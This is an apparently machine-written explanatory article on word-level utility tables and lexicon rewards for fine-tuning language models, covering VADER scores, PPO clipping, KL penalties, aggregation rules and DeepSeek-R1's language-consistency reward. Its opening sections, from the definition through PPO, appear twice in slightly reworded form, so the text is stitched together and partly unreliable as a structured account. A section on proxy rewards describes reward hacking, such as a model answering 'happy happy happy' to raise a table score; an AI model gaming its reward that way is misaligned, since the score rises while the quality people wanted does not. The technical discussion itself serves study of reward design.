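# Word-level utility tables and lexicon-based rewards in language-model fine-tuning

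## What a word-level reward is and how it trains a model

A word-level reward is a score computed by looking up each word of a text in a table of fixed numbers and adding the numbers up. Researchers use these scores to fine-tune language models, which means further training a model that can already write so that its texts score higher. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues did this with small models in 2023 and explained their set-up on the forum LessWrong with a table of four words.

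| Word | Utility |
|---|---|
| Happy | 4 |
| Sad | −3 |
| Satisfied | 3 |
| Angry | −3 |

The sentence "We went home happy and satisfied" contains two words from the table and scores 4 + 3 = 7. "He was happy until the angry phone call" scores 4 − 3 = 1. Words outside the table score 0, so the total depends only on which of the four words occur and how often.

A lexicon is a list that gives each word a score or category label fixed in advance. When a lexicon serves as a reward, so that each word maps to the number it contributes, Marks and colleagues call it a utility table. They took the numbers in theirs from VADER, a sentiment lexicon built on human ratings. A script they call the overseer does the scoring. It only turns the model's output back into words, looks them up and returns the sum of their numbers.

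### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, a policy is a rule that picks the next action in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model in training.

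*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the general method with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many rounds it settles on the switching pattern that earned points. Language-model training differs in two ways that matter for word scores. The model can already write competently when this training starts, so the training can damage that ability. The reward also usually arrives only once, after the last token, and applies to the whole completion.

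In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used the openings of IMDb film reviews as prompts. The model continued each opening, the overseer scored the opening and continuation together, and an update then adjusted the model's parameters. Scoring the opening mostly does no harm, even though the model did not write it, because its words change the total by the same amount for every continuation of that opening.

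The update works by comparison. Suppose the prompt is "The ending left me" and the model produces four completions: "happy" (4 points), "satisfied" (3), "cold" (0) and "sad" (−3). The average is 1. Subtracting it from each score gives 3, 2, −1 and −4, and these differences are the advantages, estimates of how much better or worse than usual each completion did. The training program then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

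$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion, $A$ its advantage and $\theta$ the parameters. The gradient term is the direction in which the completion becomes more likely. A positive advantage moves the model that way and a negative one moves it back. So "happy" and "satisfied" gain probability and "sad" loses it. "Cold" loses some too, although the table holds nothing against it, because zero is below the average of this batch.

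The model receives only total scores for the texts it produces, not the table itself, so a word that never appears in a sample is never rewarded. A total also doesn't separate the contributions of individual words. In the simplest algorithms, Lambert explains, every token in a completion gets the same advantage, so "the" in a cheerful sentence is reinforced as much as "happy". Over many samples, the effects on "the" should roughly cancel out, because it appears in gloomy sentences too. Other algorithms train an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, which allows a separate advantage for each one.

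### Limiting each step and limiting the total drift

The usual update algorithm, also used in the VADER experiments, is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of samples for several updates because sampling takes a lot of compute. Doing this naively often led to destructively large changes in the policy. For every sampled action, PPO tracks the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the batch was drawn, and stops rewarding changes that move this ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If "happy" had a 10 per cent chance when the model produced it, PPO rewards a rise to 12 per cent but no further until the next batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* describes this as removing an incentive, which only approximates a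 real constraint, so an update can still overshoot the band.

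## What a word-level reward is and how it trains a model

A word-level reward is a score that a program gives a text by looking up each word in a table of fixed numbers and adding up the results. Researchers use these scores to fine-tune language models, further training a model that can already write so that its texts score higher. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues did this with small models in 2023 and explained their set-up on the forum LessWrong with a table of four words.

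| Word | Utility |
|---|---|
| Happy | 4 |
| Sad | −3 |
| Satisfied | 3 |
| Angry | −3 |

The sentence "We went home happy and satisfied" contains two words from the table and scores 4 + 3 = 7. "He was happy until the angry phone call" scores 4 − 3 = 1. Words outside the table score zero, so the total depends only on which of the four words occur and how often.

A lexicon is a list of words, each with a score or category label fixed in advance. When a lexicon serves as a reward, with each word mapped to the number it contributes, Marks and colleagues call it a utility table. They took the numbers for theirs from VADER, a sentiment lexicon built on human ratings. They call the scoring script the overseer. It only turns the model's output back into words, looks them up and returns a sum.

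### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is a rule that picks the next action in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model in training, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

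*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. The thermostat first switches the heater on and off at random, then over many rounds settles on the switching that earned points. Language-model training differs in two ways that matter for word scores. The model already writes competently when this training starts, so training can damage that ability. The reward also usually arrives only once, after the last token, and applies to the whole completion.

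Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used the openings of film reviews from the site IMDb as prompts in their experiments for *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023). The model continued each opening, the overseer scored the opening and continuation together, and an update then adjusted the model's parameters. Scoring the opening mostly does no harm, even though the model did not write it, because its words shift the total by the same amount for every continuation of that opening.

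The update works by comparison. Suppose the prompt is "The ending left me" and the model produces four completions: "happy" (4 points), "satisfied" (3), "cold" (0) and "sad" (−3). The average is 1. Subtracting it from each score gives 3, 2, −1 and −4, and these differences are the advantages, estimates of how much better or worse than usual each completion did. The training program then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

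$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion, $A$ its advantage and $\theta$ the parameters. The gradient term is the direction in which the completion becomes more likely. A positive advantage moves the model that way and a negative one moves it back. So "happy" and "satisfied" gain probability and "sad" loses it. "Cold" loses some too, although the table holds nothing against it, because zero is below the average of this batch.

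During training, the model receives only the total reward for each text it generates, not the table itself, so a word that never appears in a sample is never rewarded. Lambert explains that the simplest algorithms give every token in a completion the same advantage, so "the" in a cheerful sentence is reinforced as much as "happy". Over many samples, the effects on "the" should roughly cancel, because it also appears in gloomy sentences. Other algorithms train an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, which allows a separate advantage for each one.

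### Limiting each step and limiting the total drift

The usual update algorithm, and the one used in the VADER experiments, is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it to reuse each batch of samples for several updates without the destructively large policy changes that doing so naively often caused. For every sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If "happy" had a 10 per cent chance when the model produced it, PPO encourages a rise to 12 per cent and no further until the next batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as only an approximation of a hard constraint, because PPO removes the incentive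 to leave the band but does not prevent it.

Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with PPO's ratio kept between 0.8 and 1.2, and −0.39 with no limit. The second average was negative because training on one task ended up far worse than random. Adding up word scores creates a further problem, because a long text full of scored words can earn a very large reward. Marks and colleagues saw PPO training collapse when the size of the reward was unbounded, so they also capped the reward at a fixed minimum and maximum. This is also called clipping, but it limits the reward, not PPO's ratio.

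PPO restrains each step and leaves the sum of the steps open. Ten successive rises of a fifth would take "happy" from 10 per cent to about 62. To hold the model near its starting point, researchers keep a frozen copy from before reward training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

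$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In words: sample completions from the policy, ask how much more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the two models agree completely. Writing $U(x,y)$ for the overseer's score and $D$ for the collection of prompts, the full training objective is

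$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, U(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

or expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old self. Marks and colleagues set it to 0.5. At that value a completion that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about 1.15 points, and one that has become a thousand times as likely loses about 3.45. On the raw four-word table a single "happy" would still pay for the thousandfold increase, with half a point to spare.

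The purpose of the KL penalty depends on the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) list several purposes, including keeping text coherent and on topic when the reward concerns only style. This purpose matters most when the reward is a utility table. "Happy happy happy happy" earns 16 points, and the table deducts nothing for the repetition. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that bears on grammar or sense, and it is large for such strings because the reference model gives them tiny probabilities.

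The penalty still involves a trade-off. When Ziegler and colleagues let their policy drift further from the reference model, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text. The right β is also hard to choose in advance. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off, but those models train largely on rewards based on whether an answer is correct. Rewards from a word table don't depend on correctness, so switching the penalty off looks much riskier with them.

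### Tables and learned reward models

Instead of a table, most training on human preferences uses a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human or AI judgments to score whole texts in context. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a passage, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to give the chosen one the highest score. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train for positive sentiment. The judgments were noisy. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 60 per cent of four-way choices, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

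A table avoids all this. Once the lexicon exists, scoring a text takes very little computation, and anyone can read the entries and correct one that looks wrong. Its values also stay the same throughout training, whereas a learned reward model becomes less reliable on texts unlike those it was trained on. However, the score ignores word order. "The happy dog chased the sad man" and "The sad dog chased the happy man" both score 1, and so would the same words shuffled at random. A network that reads the sentence can, at least in principle, tell these apart.

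There is some evidence that the difference matters to readers. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained on human choices with one trained on an automatic classifier of product reviews, and people preferred the human-trained policy's text in 77 per cent of cases. The classifier was a neural network that took whole passages as input. The comparison did not include a word table, but there is little reason to think one would have done better than the classifier.

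Researchers use a table partly because its rewards are easy to compute. They had long trained translation and summarization systems on scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. A utility table is an even simpler score of this kind.

The more interesting reason is that a table lets researchers check precisely whether a model has learned its reward, because they know the exact reward for each word. When people supply the feedback, nobody can write down exactly what they rewarded, so this check can't be precise. Marks and colleagues chose the VADER task for this purpose. They could estimate how positive or negative the model's internal activity represented each word as being, and compare that estimate with the word's score in the table.

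Ziegler and colleagues used the same strategy, with their review classifier in place of the human labeler. Since they knew the reward, they could count how many simulated judgments it took to do nearly as well as training on the reward directly, and found it took 20,000 to 60,000. They could also estimate the best policy possible at a given distance from the reference model, and found that theirs was still well short of it after two million training samples. Results from such simple rewards may not carry over to real preferences. Marks and colleagues added two tasks based on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to come closer to ordinary practice.

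### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable score used in place of the quality the designer wants. The four-word table might be a proxy for cheerful writing, which no script can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving the quality it stands for. A model that answered every prompt with "happy happy happy" would be hacking the table.

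So the same table can be the true reward in a study that tests whether a model has absorbed the table's numbers, and a proxy in a study that aims for better reviews.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate when a proxy reward misleads, using an example with the same arithmetic as a utility table. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the sum of fixed values for the rooms it cleans. If each room is truly worth 1 and the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a plan with a higher reward never has a lower true value. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but has a lower true value (1 versus 2).

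Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable when such a reversal exists anywhere among the available policies. A word table is hackable by this definition, since it scores "happy happy happy" at 12 and "We were satisfied with the meal" at 3, but so are almost all other proxies. They prove that when policies may choose at random, as language models do, a proxy is safe from reversals only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative, because it counts a proxy as hackable whether or not a limited amount of training would ever lead to a reversal.

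*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. For a fine-tuned language model, the natural base policy is the reference model, the model as it was before fine-tuning, so the test is whether readers prefer the reference model's text to the fine-tuned model's.

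## How words get scores and how scores become a reward

The scores in Marks and colleagues' table come from paid workers who rated individual words outside any sentence. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected those ratings to build VADER, a sentiment lexicon for social media posts. Other tables base their scores on word counts in a large body of text, or give every word on a topic list the same weight. The rule for combining the scores matters at least as much as their source, because it determines whether long, short or dense texts get the highest reward.

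### Ratings by people

Hutto and Gilbert started from three established word lists and added emoticons, acronyms such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh", which gave them more than 9,000 candidates. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, rated each candidate from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). A word's valence is the average of its ten ratings. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Some older lists didn't record how positive or negative a word was. LIWC, a dictionary popular with psychologists, only sorts words into categories such as positive and negative emotion, so a program using it gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score.

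They then dropped candidates whose average rating was zero or whose ratings had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.5 or more. This left just over 7,500 entries. The limit on spread is loose. If six raters give a word +3 and four give it −3, the standard deviation is about 3 and the word is dropped. But if seven give it +2 and three give it −2, the standard deviation is only about 1.9, so the word stays in the lexicon with a valence of 0.8, a score none of the ten raters gave.

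The checks on VADER's raters were stricter. Each rater had to score at least 80 per cent on a college-level reading test, and then 90 per cent in a training session on rating sentiment. Every batch of 25 items included five whose typical ratings the researchers already knew, and they discarded the whole batch if a worker strayed too far from those ratings on three of the five. They also asked for the score that "most other people" would choose, and paid a bonus to workers who came close to the group average. In pilot tests, that wording narrowed the spread of scores without significantly shifting the averages. A VADER value therefore estimates common opinion, and the bonus probably accounts for some of the agreement among raters.

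Averaging ten ratings also leaves some noise. If a word's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.3. The gap of 1.2 between "good" and "great" is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 0.2 between two near-synonyms could easily be. In training, the model still gets the extra 0.2 of reward for choosing the higher-scoring word.

On a collection of 4,200 tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.88 with the average judgment of 20 people, about as closely as one person's judgments did. Those scores came from the complete VADER program, which adjusts for negation and emphasis, whereas Marks and colleagues used only the scores for individual words. Hutto and Gilbert found that the adjustments raised correlations by about 5 per cent on average across the lexicons and classifiers they tried, so the word scores alone would probably match people's judgments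 somewhat less closely.

Rating scales have known weaknesses. Two people may use "2" and "3" for the same feeling, one person may answer differently on another day, and some people keep to one part of the scale. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, asked for comparisons instead. In this method, best-worst scaling, a person sees four words and picks the most positive and the least positive. The two answers settle five of the six possible pairs: if A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains open. Each of the 20,007 words appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, which makes 48 judgments per word. The score is

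$$s(w) = \frac{\text{times chosen best} - \text{times chosen worst}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

A word that people chose as best 30 times out of 48 and as worst 3 times would score (30 − 3)/48, or about 0.56. Mohammad then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, where "happy" scores 1.000 and "toxic" 0.008.

To test reliability, he split the judgments at random into two halves, computed scores from each half and correlated them. For valence the correlation was 0.95, against 0.91 for an earlier lexicon of 13,915 words built from rating-scale judgments. The improvement was much larger for arousal (how active or calm a word feels), from 0.69 to about 0.9. A sentiment reward needs only valence, so it would gain little from the change of method. The choice of lexicon matters more, because the valence scores in these two correlated at only 0.81, and two models trained on them would learn noticeably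 different tables.

Mohammad went back to a rating scale, from −3 to +3, for the words he added later. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) contains 55,001 entries, 10,073 of them phrases, and gives a split-half correlation of 0.99 for the new valence ratings. The two reliability figures give little reason to think that valence ratings need comparisons, though they come from different words and so don't show that scales are better. The 2025 edition puts old and new entries on one scale from −1 to 1, although they measure slightly different things. An average rating of 0 means that people, on balance, found the word neutral, whereas a best-worst score at the midpoint means that they picked the word as best as often as worst among the words shown with it.

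When a lexicon is used as a reward, it matters where its scale puts zero. VADER scores neutral words as zero, so negative words lower a text's total. On the 2018 NRC scale, "toxic" scores 0.008, so adding it to a text would raise the total slightly. ANEW, a 1999 lexicon with a scale from 1 to 9, scores "betray" at 1.68, so a model rewarded with the raw sum would gain by repeating "betray". Subtracting the scale's midpoint from every entry solves most of this problem.

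Mohammad also warns users not to draw conclusions about a single sentence from the scores of its words, and recommends comparing large amounts of text. Word-level rewards score single short texts, but training averages over thousands of them, which should largely cancel random errors but not errors that recur in the same kind of sentence.

### Word frequency and topic lists

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, scored words without raters. They wanted a model to rewrite scientific abstracts in plainer words, and took a word's frequency as a sign of how easy it is. A word's score is the natural logarithm of the number of times it occurs per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 (about 133,000 occurrences per billion) and "colossal" scores 7.3 (about 1,500). The logarithm reduces this ninetyfold difference in frequency to a gap of 4.5 points.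 Without it, "the" would outweigh every other word in a text.

For the 100,000 most common words, the frequency is the actual count. For all other words, including those that never occur in Wikipedia, a regression estimates the frequency from the word's length and short fragments of its spelling, so a long word with unusual letter sequences should get a low estimate. This avoids a problem with hand-made lexicons, which give any missing word a score of zero.

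They also subtracted 10 from the scores and set any score that had been below 10 to zero. Applied word by word, this would give "big" a score of 1.8 and "colossal" a score of zero. The reward would then favor common words, but it would not favor "colossal" over a rarer word, such as the name of an obscure enzyme.

The reward gives the average word score a weight of 4 and includes a smaller penalty for long sentences. Wang and colleagues separated the two because training on a standard readability formula, which combines word length and sentence length, tended to produce short sentences that were still full of jargon.

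A word's frequency is only a rough guide to how easy it is to understand. Wang and colleagues compared 3,430 pairs of abstracts and "significance statements", short explanations of the same studies for readers outside the field. The abstracts averaged 12.0 on the frequency score and the statements 11.9. The researchers conclude that the statements' vocabulary is often just as hard. That may be right, since the statements' words are also slightly longer. However, the average covers every word, including "the" and "of", so it could also hide a modest improvement in the few words that readers find hard.

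A topic list needs no ratings or counts. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used four word lists on kitchens, fantasy, politics and computers, all taken from earlier work. A text scored 1 if it contained at least one word from the chosen list and 0 otherwise. Such a list is quick to write, but this scoring treats a passing mention the same as a whole page on the subject.

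Khalifa and colleagues also tried single words of varying rarity. "US" had a frequency of about 7 in 1,000 under the original model, and "amusing" about 6 in 100,000. A rare word gives reward training few examples to learn from. If those figures are shares of texts, and a batch holds 64 texts, as it did for Marks and colleagues, "amusing" would appear in about one in 260 batches. In the other batches, every text would score 0, so no completion would be favored over another. A longer list helps because a text can score by containing any word on it.

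### From tokens to words

A language model's tokens often don't match a lexicon's entries. "Satisfied" may be split into "satis" and "fied", neither of which is in the table, so the overseer turns the tokens back into text and then divides it into words. For the second step, Marks and colleagues used spaCy, a common text-processing library. Wang and colleagues used a different program, which keeps hyphenated words whole and splits contractions. Such details can change a score, because a program that keeps "well-made" whole will find no entry for it in a table that lists only "well".

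Capital letters cause similar trouble. One of the single words Khalifa and colleagues tested was "US", which becomes the pronoun "us" if a program lowercases the text before looking up each word.

Words also take different endings. A table can list every form separately, or the program can reduce each word to its dictionary form before the lookup. Most of the single words that Mohammad added in 2025 come from a collection of dictionary forms, so a plain lookup would miss many plurals and past tenses. But reducing words can make them more ambiguous. For example, "boring" becomes "bore", which also means to drill a hole. Variant spellings need their own entries either way, and VADER lists both "sucks" and "sux" at −1.5.

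The 2025 lexicon has scores for about 10,000 phrases, which a program will miss if it looks up one word at a time. Mohammad's *Breaking Bad* also describes ratings for the words inside those phrases, so a program that searches for phrases must avoid counting their words a second time.

After all this, some words will still have no entry. With VADER, a newly coined insult then scores zero, the same as "carpet".

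### Sum, mean, presence and proportion

The review sentence "The cast was great, the music good, but the plot was boring and the ending terrible" has 16 words. In the VADER lexicon, "great" scores 3.1, "good" 1.9, "boring" −1.3 and "terrible" −2.1, and the other twelve words count as zero. There are four common ways to turn these scores into one number.

- The sum is 3.1 + 1.9 − 1.3 − 2.1 = 1.6.
- The mean divides the sum by the number of words, 1.6 / 16 = 0.1.
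- Presence needs a list without scores. If the list is "good" and "great", the sentence contains at least one of them and scores 1.
- The proportion of listed words, with the same list, is 2 / 16 = 0.125.

The rules come apart when the text changes.

| Text | Sum | Mean | Presence | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence (16 words) | 1.6 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 |
| The sentence plus "It runs two hours." (20 words) | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 |
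| The sentence written twice (32 words) | 3.2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 |
| "Great." (1 word) | 3.1 | 3.10 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is the sum of the word scores, writing the same thing twice doubles it, and adding neutral information doesn't change it. A mean or a proportion stays the same under repetition, but it falls when the reviewer adds neutral information such as the running time, and it is highest for a one-word review. A reward based only on presence is the same for all four texts.

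The effect of adding one more word shows why. Suppose a text has $n$ words with mean score $m$, and the model adds a word worth $v$. The sum rises by $v$, whatever the text already contains. The mean changes by

$$\frac{v - m}{n + 1},$$

so a word helps only if it scores above the current mean. Adding "good" to the one-word review "Great" lowers the mean from 3.1 to 2.5. A presence reward changes only with the first listed word. After that the model has nothing more to gain, which makes presence the least demanding of the four rules and also the least informative.

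Some programs divide by the number of listed words instead of all words. The review sentence then scores 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, and the running time no longer affects the score. A long review whose only listed word is "great" would score 3.1, the same as "Great" alone.

None of these rules can express a goal about many texts at once, such as having half of all generated biographies describe women. Rewarding each biography that describes a woman would push the share towards 100 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues handle such goals by scoring each text 0 or 1 and setting a target for the average score across all the model's texts.

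### The clipped sum

Marks and colleagues used a sum with two changes. For a text $s$, and with $V(w)$ as the VADER valence of a word, the reward is

$$R(s) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{w \in s} V(w),\; -10,\; +10\Big).$$

The clip function, with limits of −10 and +10 here, prevents PPO training from collapsing. The review sentence scores 1.6 / 5 = 0.32, and each "great" contributes 0.62.

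A text reaches the upper limit at a raw total of 50, which takes 17 uses of "great" with no negative words to offset them. Few ordinary passages of review length would score that high, so the limit should matter mostly for degenerate text. Even there, repeating "great" still raises the reward until the seventeenth use.

Dividing by 5 looks like mere tidying, but it changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Apart from the clipping,

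$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{5}\big(\mathbb{E}[U] - 5\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big),$$

where $U$ is the raw sum. The penalty weight of 0.5 therefore works like a weight of 2.5 on the original VADER numbers. On the scaled table, one "great" pays for making a text about 3.5 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Without the scaling it would pay for a factor of almost 500. Anyone who compares penalty weights between experiments needs to know the scale of the table as well.

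The sum includes the opening of the film review, so the limits can hide differences between continuations. If the opening has a raw total of 45, a continuation that adds 5 points and one that adds 20 both get a reward of 10, and training doesn't favor the better one. This should be rare with short openings.

Comparisons between different openings are a bigger concern, because a cheerful opening raises the reward regardless of the continuation. The additional network that PPO usually trains to predict rewards should remove most of this effect. Scoring the opening and continuation together does help when the opening stops in the middle of a word, because the program can still recognize the word once the model completes it.

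The opening would matter more under other rules. With a presence reward, an opening that contains a listed word would give every continuation a 1, so the model would learn nothing from that prompt. With a mean, a long opening would reduce the effect of each word in the continuation. Replacing a neutral word with "great" adds 0.31 to the mean when a 10-word continuation is scored on its own, but only 0.06 when a 40-word opening is scored with it.

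Some systems score only words that the trained agent did not write. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built agents that collect colored shapes in a game while a human teacher comments. A program estimates each comment's sentiment and works out what the comment refers to. For example, "Good job" counts in favor of whatever the agent has just collected. A regression over many comments then estimates how much the teacher values each color and shape. Because the teacher writes the comments, the agent can't raise its score by choosing cheerful words.

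### Penalties inside the training loss

A word list can also shape training without a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give a higher probability to each next token in human-written examples. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives those tokens low probabilities. In *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021) added a penalty for technical words to this loss. They trained their model on 3,568 medical abstracts, each paired with a plain-language summary.

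The word scores came from a logistic regression classifier, which adds up one weight per token. It learned to tell abstracts from plain summaries and was right 92.7 per cent of the time. Its weights form a table much like a sentiment lexicon, but they come from training rather than human ratings. The table contains less jargon than one might expect. Among the strongest signs of an abstract were "0" (−7.3), "%" (−5.4) and "CI", short for confidence interval (−5.0), while the strongest sign of a plain summary was "people" (4.7).

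Only the tokens with negative weights enter the penalty. A formula turns each weight $w_j$ into a positive share, so that all the shares add up to 1:

$$w'_j = \frac{e^{|w_j|/T}}{\sum_i e^{|w_i|/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply the shares differ. At the chosen value of 2, the share for "0" is about seven times the share for "bias", whose weight is −3.3. The term that Devaraj and colleagues add to the loss is

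$$-\,\alpha \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}_{j,t}\; w'_j \,\log\big(1 - p(s_j \mid y_{<t}, x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the abstract, $y_{<t}$ is the human-written summary up to position $t$, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the penalized token $s_j$ as the next one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{j,t}$ is 1 if $s_j$ is the model's most likely choice at that position and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only where the model is leaning towards a technical word. The logarithm makes confident choices expensive. Before weighting, a probability of 50 per cent costs 0.69 and one of 99 per cent costs 4.6. The researchers set $\alpha$, the overall strength, to 100.

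The penalty acts on a particular token at a particular position, unlike a reward for a whole text. It needs no sampling, so training takes less compute. But the model trains only on the openings of human-written summaries and gets no feedback on the texts it would write itself.

The penalty lowered the average reading level from US school grade 13.4 to 12.0 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length. The human-written summaries scored 13.1. However, Devaraj and colleagues had argued that a language model trained on scientific papers separates technical from plain text better than the formula does, and by this measure the score was 0.55 with or without the penalty.

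The summaries also shrank from 228 tokens to 164 on average. The researchers attribute this partly to the token penalties, which discourage the model from copying statistics from the abstract. Leaving out statistics makes a summary easier to read but can also remove findings. Stronger penalties produced more invented statements, misspellings and repetition, and at strengths of 1,000 and above the text became much less coherent.

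### Language consistency in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a proportion reward in the training of a large reasoning model. An earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the next model, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}.$$

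The reward is the proportion of words in the model's written reasoning that are in the right language, so if 50 of 500 words are in the wrong one, the reward is 0.9. The word "list" is a whole language, and every word on it counts the same. Because the reward is a proportion, the model can't raise it just by writing more. Using the formula requires deciding what counts as a word, since reasoning about mathematics or programming is full of symbols and code, and Chinese is written without spaces between words.

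The developers added this number directly to the other rewards, so its influence depends on how much the others vary. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples 16 answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage from its reward $r_i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If all 16 answers are correct and well formatted, and half have a language score of 1.00 and half 0.98, their advantages after division by the standard deviation are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the language scores were equal and half of the answers were wrong. A small difference in language can therefore determine the whole update on easy questions. The same division would also cancel the factor of one fifth in Marks and colleagues' formula, apart from the effect of the limits.

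To test whether the language reward hurts performance, the developers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward scored about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. The developers accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read. The coding score may have fallen because some of the language mixing was useful to the model, or because the word count handles code badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

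DeepSeek-AI also used a word list purely for measurement. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the researchers counted them in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold, although the reward depended only on correctness and format.

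## What training on word scores does to a model's probabilities

KL-penalized training aims to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. This objective has exactly one best solution, given by a short formula. With a utility table, the formula gives each word a fixed factor that raises or lowers the probability of every text containing it. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula still shows where a word-level reward pushes a model, including towards effects that aren't in the table.

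### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of writing completion $y$, $\pi(y)$ the policy's, and $r(y)$ the reward. The policy should maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

while its probabilities still add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Add $\lambda(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1)$ to the expression, differentiate with respect to the probability of one text, and set the result to zero:

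$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every text. Taking exponentials turns this into

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy's probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. This reweighting is called exponential tilting.

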